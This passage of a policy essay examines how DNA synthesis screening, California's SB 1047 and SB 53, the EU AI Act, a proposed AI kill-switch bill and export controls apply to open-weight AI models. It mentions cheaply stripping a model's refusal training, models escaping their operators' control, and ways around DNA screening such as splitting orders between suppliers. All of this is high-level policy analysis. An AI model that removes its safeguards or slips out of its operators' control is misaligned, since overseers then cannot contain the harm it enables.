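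These bills have unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter for mandatory screening, signed in June by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA companies. AI companies benefit when somebody else guards against misuse of their products, and DNA companies that already screen want their cheaper competitors to bear the same cost. Mandatory screening would serve both interests, and it would also work against people using open models.

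European rules are less advanced. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* lists Britain, the EU and New Zealand among the governments that have put forward guidance or legislation. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance and doesn't seem to have a binding rule in force. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, which ARI (2026), an American policy group, described as pending in January. The law doesn't seem to have taken effect yet.

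American rules could still have some influence abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep their American customers. That would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but it gives suppliers without American customers no reason to screen.

DNA screening doesn't depend on anyone who runs a model, but it is fairly centralised within its own field, somewhat like Bostrom's proposal for closely monitored DNA companies. It intrudes on privacy much less than monitoring a chatbot does, because few people ever order DNA, and those who do reveal far less about themselves than chatbot users do.

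### Machines that print DNA on a desk

A desktop synthesis machine lets a laboratory make its own DNA. If nobody controls what the machine will make, its owner can avoid a supplier's screening.

The new American policy requires new machines to run only jobs that verified screening software has approved, with limited exceptions for working offline. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), Diggans explains that a 2023 American executive order encouraged manufacturers to check who buys the machines, in order to create several layers of control.

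A lock built into a DNA synthesizer has some of the weakness of a safeguard built into a model's weights, because the owner has the machine and may try to defeat the lock. But synthesizers are easier to control than open-weight models, because they are much harder to copy and the manufacturer can know who bought each one.

DNA synthesis machines already in laboratories are a bigger problem. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports a warning by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the policy applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it. Gronvall adds that people can also alter existing DNA instead of synthesising it from scratch, so screening doesn't block every way to make a dangerous pathogen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that customers could split an order between suppliers, none of whom would see the whole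 order. He still thinks the policy will make misuse harder.

Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But after the Microsoft study he warned that focusing on flaws in screening software could distract people from secret state weapons programmes, which he considers a larger threat. A government with its own laboratories and machines doesn't need a commercial supplier, so screening mostly defends against individuals and small groups, who are also the most likely to need a chatbot's help.

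### Whether biology favours the attacker

If screening fails once and someone releases a new virus, it will spread far faster than anyone can develop, test and produce a vaccine. Amodei's doubts about open-weight models rest largely on this imbalance, which is the strongest objection to relying on safeguards outside the model. IFP expects that people would respond to an attack in the near future much as they did to Covid, by staying at home and waiting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further and calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

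If 100 people catch a virus, each infected person infects two others, and each round of infection takes five days, then about 100,000 people will catch it in the tenth round, 50 days later. Even a vaccine developed in record time would arrive too late for most of them.

Other defences can start before there is a vaccine. Screening DNA orders works before anyone has made the virus. If each infected person infects two others and doctors or laboratories notice the outbreak two rounds of infection earlier, the response begins with a quarter as many new cases. Good masks, cleaner indoor air and isolation work against an airborne virus that nobody has identified yet. If they cut transmission by 60%, each person infects 0.8 others instead of two, and 100 new cases fall to about 11 after ten rounds.

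This is a good reply in principle. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a national plan around much the same idea, with separate chapters on prevention, detection, tracing an attack to its source, and response. AI may help with some of this work, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that using AI for defence deserves at least as much attention as the threat. Gronvall likewise wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural epidemics.

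In practice, most of these defences are incomplete. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues begin their chapter on detection with the failures of monitoring during Covid. Masks help only if governments have stored enough of them and people wear them, and a virus that spreads before it causes symptoms will have infected people before anyone raises the alarm. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, cutting transmission by 40% would lower that number to 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing.

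The objection is right about vaccines, but it doesn't show that defence is hopeless. It is a strong reason to build the other defences now, because nobody can stockpile masks or fit air filters in the first weeks of an epidemic. Until those defences are in place, a developer whose model could substantially help a novice make such a virus has good reason to withhold the weights.

### Why software is different

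A software company can often send a fix to millions of computers within days at almost no cost. Patching the DNA screening software still took ten months, though much of that time went into finding out how large the problem was. Eric Horvitz, who led the Microsoft project, hopes that screening tools will eventually update themselves in the background, as Windows does. Nobody can distribute a vaccine that way, because someone has to make and administer every dose.

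Biology is slow for the attacker too, at least at first. A hacker's agents can try thousands of attacks in a weekend, and little is lost when one fails. In Hong and colleagues' study, most participants failed to finish the central tasks in eight weeks, even though they had the materials. Once a virus is spreading, however, only the defenders still have slow work to do. A check that stops someone at the ordering stage is therefore much more valuable in biology than a similar check would be in software, where people can repair most of the damage afterwards.

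## Laws on monitoring and shutdown

Unlike a DNA supplier, which can refuse an order because it sees the order first, the developer of an open-weight model never sees what people ask a downloaded copy. It therefore could not comply with a law that required it to monitor or switch off every copy. Legislators have mostly limited monitoring and shutdown duties to the copies a developer still runs, or placed other duties on the developer before it publishes the weights.

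### SB 1047 and its shutdown clause

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown".

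Many supporters of open models saw this as a threat to publishing weights at all. That August, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared someone might delete it.

The final wording was narrower than that. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, any "covered model controlled by a developer", and any derivatives the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

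Other duties in SB 1047 covered copies held by other people, since the bill counted even unmodified copies as derivatives. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not publish a model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, and when testing, it had to consider what derivatives other people might make.

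Open-model developers had a real reason to object to SB 1047's requirement for appropriate safeguards, though not to its shutdown clause. Refusal training is so easy to remove that a developer could hardly have called it an appropriate safeguard for published weights. The developer would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe without refusals. The bill's supporters saw no conflict with openness. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that developers could publish any model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked certain very hazardous abilities. The bill could well have prevented publication of a model that had those abilities.

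Under an earlier draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, the test was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, taking later modifications into account. Reasonable care was a fairer standard, because the earlier test came close to requiring developers to prove a negative about a model that other people will keep changing.

Under the bill, a person who fine-tuned a model counted as a developer with duties only if they spent more than $10 million on computing. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, far below that threshold.

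It also required large cloud companies to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the models that customer was training or running. This would seldom have stopped a copy outside the developer's control, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. Five chips, barely enough to hold a compressed GLM-5.3, together perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need over 600 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations required to train a covered model.

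In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models and might leave out smaller ones that were just as dangerous. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model published three months after the veto, supports his point. DeepSeek's figures imply that training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (six for each of 37 billion active weights, on each of 14.8 trillion tokens), about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold.

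### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has had separate rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation requirement but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, open-weight models whose licences forbid commercial use or limit the number of users don't qualify.

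The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". The Act presumes such risks when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the European Commission can add other models to the category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents, even if they publish the weights.

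The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, includes examples of how developers could track an open model. Some of its examples, such as logging inputs and outputs, work only on a hosted service. Others also work for published weights, such as collecting complaints, paying people who find faults, and checking forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how the model is used. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on incidents involving a model: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. These deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they don't apply if it never finds out.

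The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, because anyone can then get the weights without stealing them.

The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This could end all use of a hosted model in Europe, but no one can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

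Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Removing a model's refusals uses far less computing than this threshold or the one in California's bill.

### Frameworks and incident reports

After the veto, California passed a lighter law, SB 53, with no shutdown duty and no ban on risky releases. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish basic information about a new model when they deploy it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Making a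 model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so these duties apply to open releases too.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It relies on frameworks published by developers with over $500 million in revenue, and gives those developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Before releasing an open model, its developer can report any theft of the weights and describe its tests, including attempts to retrain the model for harm like those OpenAI made on gpt-oss. After release, the developer can report only what happens on its own hosted version, if it has one, and what it learns from researchers, victims or the police.

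Some of the legal categories also don't fit open-weight models. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident if someone is hurt as a result, but when anyone may download the weights, no access is unauthorised. A catastrophe still counts as an incident if the developer discovers that its model contributed. The developer of an open-weight model could therefore obey both laws and never file a report, whether its model was harmless or had caused harm that nobody traced to it.

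The frameworks are more useful for open models, because a developer writes them before it releases the weights. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking commitments the developer has published, so a company that has promised to test fine-tuned versions before each release has to do so. But the company decides what to promise, and a young firm can publish a very capable model long before its revenue reaches the $500 million threshold.

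### Washington's testing framework

American federal policy has been more favorable to open weights. According to Semafor, the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

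Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. It covers only closed models and does not restrict open models once they are released, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Chinese open-weight models are exempt like other open-weight models, as Fung (2026) notes in *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. Officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Fortune (2026) reported that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, using tests that may be classified.

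On safety grounds, the exemption covers the wrong type of model. If officials miss a fault in a hosted model before release, they can still have the model switched off, as they did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but they can't do that with an open model, so they have to catch any fault in the weeks before its release.

One likely reason for the exemption is that the framework is voluntary. Chinese developers have little reason to give their models to the American government, and testing only American open models would slow down the companies that Washington wants to compete with Chinese developers. But early testing of a foreign open model is possible. The British and American institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out.

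Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would require testing of open and closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, through a programme in the Department of Energy. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part, and "deploy" expressly includes releasing an open-source system. The penalty would be $1 million a day. A daily fine suits an open release poorly, because nearly all the harm would already be done even if the developer withdrew the download after one day.

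### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

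The accord seems to have no exception or special rule for open weights. It is addressed to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, and two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, have published weights, as Tom's Hardware notes. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not sign. If Meta or Nvidia publishes the weights of such a model, most of the accord still makes sense, because an auditor can check the training and tests before release. But monitoring during deployment makes sense only on the company's own servers.

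The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety and accepted that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### A kill switch for hosted models

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bring back the shutdown duty in a different form. It would apply to any company that operates a model costing over $100 million in computing to develop, offers it to others through a programming interface, "hosted service" or similar means, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. These conditions cover whoever runs the model, although the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would bind developers of the most powerful systems.

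Such a company would have to be able to cut off a user, stop the model from answering and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take these steps, and ignoring an order could cost it $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to respond, but the order would stay in force during that time. The company could also go to court. This is much closer to a proper procedure than the letter Anthropic received in June.

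Under these definitions, a developer that only publishes weights has no shutdown duty, but a large inference host running the same model has one. This could change, because the department would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make weights available.

The bill mostly covers incidents in which a model escapes its operators' control. Its emergency power may not apply if a criminal attacks a hospital with a model that remains under human control. The bill would have fit the attack on Hugging Face better than the 2025 spying campaign, but it excludes incidents during structured testing, which OpenAI was conducting at the time.

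### Export controls and where they can act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The most practical one is before training, when a developer needs thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive, hard to hide and made by few companies. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls control of computing power the only realistically enforceable option, because anyone can copy software almost for free.

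Export rules could also cover closed weights sent abroad and, more doubtfully, foreign access to a hosted model that a rival might distil. They have little effect on weights that are already public, because American export law generally does not cover published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones, so a company could have avoided the licence by publishing its weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

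Chip controls work slowly and can't affect a model that already exists. They may also become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. Alibaba and Huawei had systems built on their own chips ready to run Kimi K3 when its weights were released. But running a model takes far less computing than training one, so this doesn't prove that China could train a successor to K3 without American chips.

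In July, the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Such a ban would be closer to an import control. It could stop American companies from building on these models, hosts from serving them and sites like Hugging Face from distributing them. This would make casual misuse less convenient, but it would do little to stop attackers abroad or those at home who were already breaking the law. Defenders like Hugging Face would be among the first to comply, so they would also lose the use of GLM-5.2.

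### China's own position

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Beijing's decisions may matter more than Washington's. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the Chinese government has not yet decided. In July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which many people took as an endorsement of open weights. But in the same speech he called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control.

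The Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights at any time. Writing in mid-August, Webster infers from this that officials did not think DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 posed an unacceptable risk. Officials evidently accepted GLM-5.3 as well.

They have good reasons to allow these releases. Open models spread Chinese technology around the world, win their developers attention and investors, and undercut expensive American services. Chinese companies are also short of chips, and publishing the weights lets others supply the computing power.

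Webster doubts that China will clamp down on open models once dissidents can use them against the Communist Party, though some observers expect it to. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China must pass identity checks and use closely watched platforms, whether a person or a model wrote the message. China also regulates AI services hosted inside the country in unusual detail. It can be relaxed about the weights partly because it controls hosts and users so tightly. A democracy couldn't copy that arrangement without giving up a good deal of privacy and free speech.

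Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Such attacks would give Beijing and Washington a shared reason to test models before release, though each might still welcome a model that mainly threatened the other.

### Tiered release

A regulator could tie the form of release to test results instead of choosing between a ban and free publication. A developer could immediately publish a model with no serious hazardous abilities. A model that was good at finding software flaws might have to stay on a hosted service for some months, with vetted defenders getting access first. If tests suggested that a model could substantially help a novice make a virus, the developer would have to keep its weights private.

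Companies already do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels of vetted access, and Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks. Mishcon de Reya favours tiered access with real accountability, because lawyers and security testers often need help with work that ordinary filters block. The firm also thinks that rules based on a model's abilities are easier to justify legally than rules based on its openness, and that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

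The tiers would depend on accurate tests. Three wrong settings nearly led Japan's AI Safety Institute to conclude that GLM-5.3 was poor at writing exploits, and under a tiered rule that mistake could have led to an early release of the weights. The tiers would also need regular review as other developers' open models catch up.

### Whom the rules bind

| Who | What they control after release | Rules that apply or would apply |
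|---|---|---|
| Developer | Later versions and its own hosted copies | In force: SB 53 and the EU AI Act. From January: RAISE. Proposed: S. 2938 |
| Host | Customers, requests and its running copies | In force: Chinese rules on hosted services. Proposed: the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Modifier | The altered version and whether to share it | EU developer duties only after very heavy retraining; bans on certain abuse tools |
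| User | What happens with the answers | Ordinary criminal law and the model's licence |

General AI laws barely cover people who strip out a model's refusals and post the result for thousands of others, because those laws measure a modification by how much computing it takes. Yet these people act deliberately, often in public and under an account name. Britain's offence of adapting image generators to make child abuse images depends instead on the purpose of the modification. Legislators could take the same approach to hacking or biological weapons, but they would have to protect researchers who remove safeguards to study a model, and defenders who need one that doesn't refuse.

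Hosts are easier to regulate, at least for the largest models. But no American or European law in force seems to give hosts a general duty to look for dangerous misuse of open models.

### Whether duties should follow control

It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they can control. A developer cannot monitor copies of a model that others run privately, so punishing it for failing to do so would only punish it for publishing the model. By the same principle, anyone who hosts a model should monitor that service, anyone who modifies a model should be responsible for the modified version, and anyone who uses a model should be responsible for crimes they commit with it.

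The obvious objection to a law that applies only to models under a developer's present control is that developers can choose to give up control. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One hosts its model and must keep logs, maintain a kill switch and obey emergency orders. The other publishes the weights and has none of these duties, although it has made the danger much harder to contain. The law therefore rewards the second company for giving up control. Washington's testing framework and the Kill Switch Act both have this flaw in their current form.

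In other areas of law, a company can be liable for a product it no longer controls. A company that sells a car with faulty brakes can be liable for a crash because it controlled the decision to sell. Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. The developer has complete control until then and knows it will have almost none afterwards, so the law can reasonably expect more care at that point. SB 1047 took this approach, limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer still ran but requiring reasonable care over what other people might do with the rest.

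The comparison with cars is limited because faulty brakes fail drivers who use the car properly, while the worst harms from an open model involve a criminal who has often removed its safeguards first. Mishcon de Reya notes that no precedent yet settles whether publishing a model that later enables a large attack is negligence. If courts held developers responsible for everything strangers did, hardly anyone could afford to publish a capable model, and the public would lose many harmless ones. Under a narrower rule, courts would ask whether the developer could have foreseen a severe harm, whether it tested for that harm with the safeguards removed, and whether the release added much to what people could already do. SB 1047 included a version of the last question by excluding harm from information that ordinary people could reasonably find elsewhere.

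A developer also keeps a little control over a model after publishing it, and some duties could reasonably last as long as that control does. The developer can read reports of misuse, warn the hosts and hubs that distribute the model, publish a corrected version and hold back the next one. None of these steps is very expensive, and the EU already expects similar ones from developers of the largest models.

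A government can enforce even well-designed release requirements only against developers within its reach. The EU can fine a Chinese company that does business in Europe, but it has much less power over one that earns nothing there and posts its model online. Strict rules in one country could also lead developers to release their models elsewhere. These limits are a reason to seek agreement with Beijing on testing before release, as Amodei proposes, and to regulate domestic hosts, which a government can reach wherever the model was developed.
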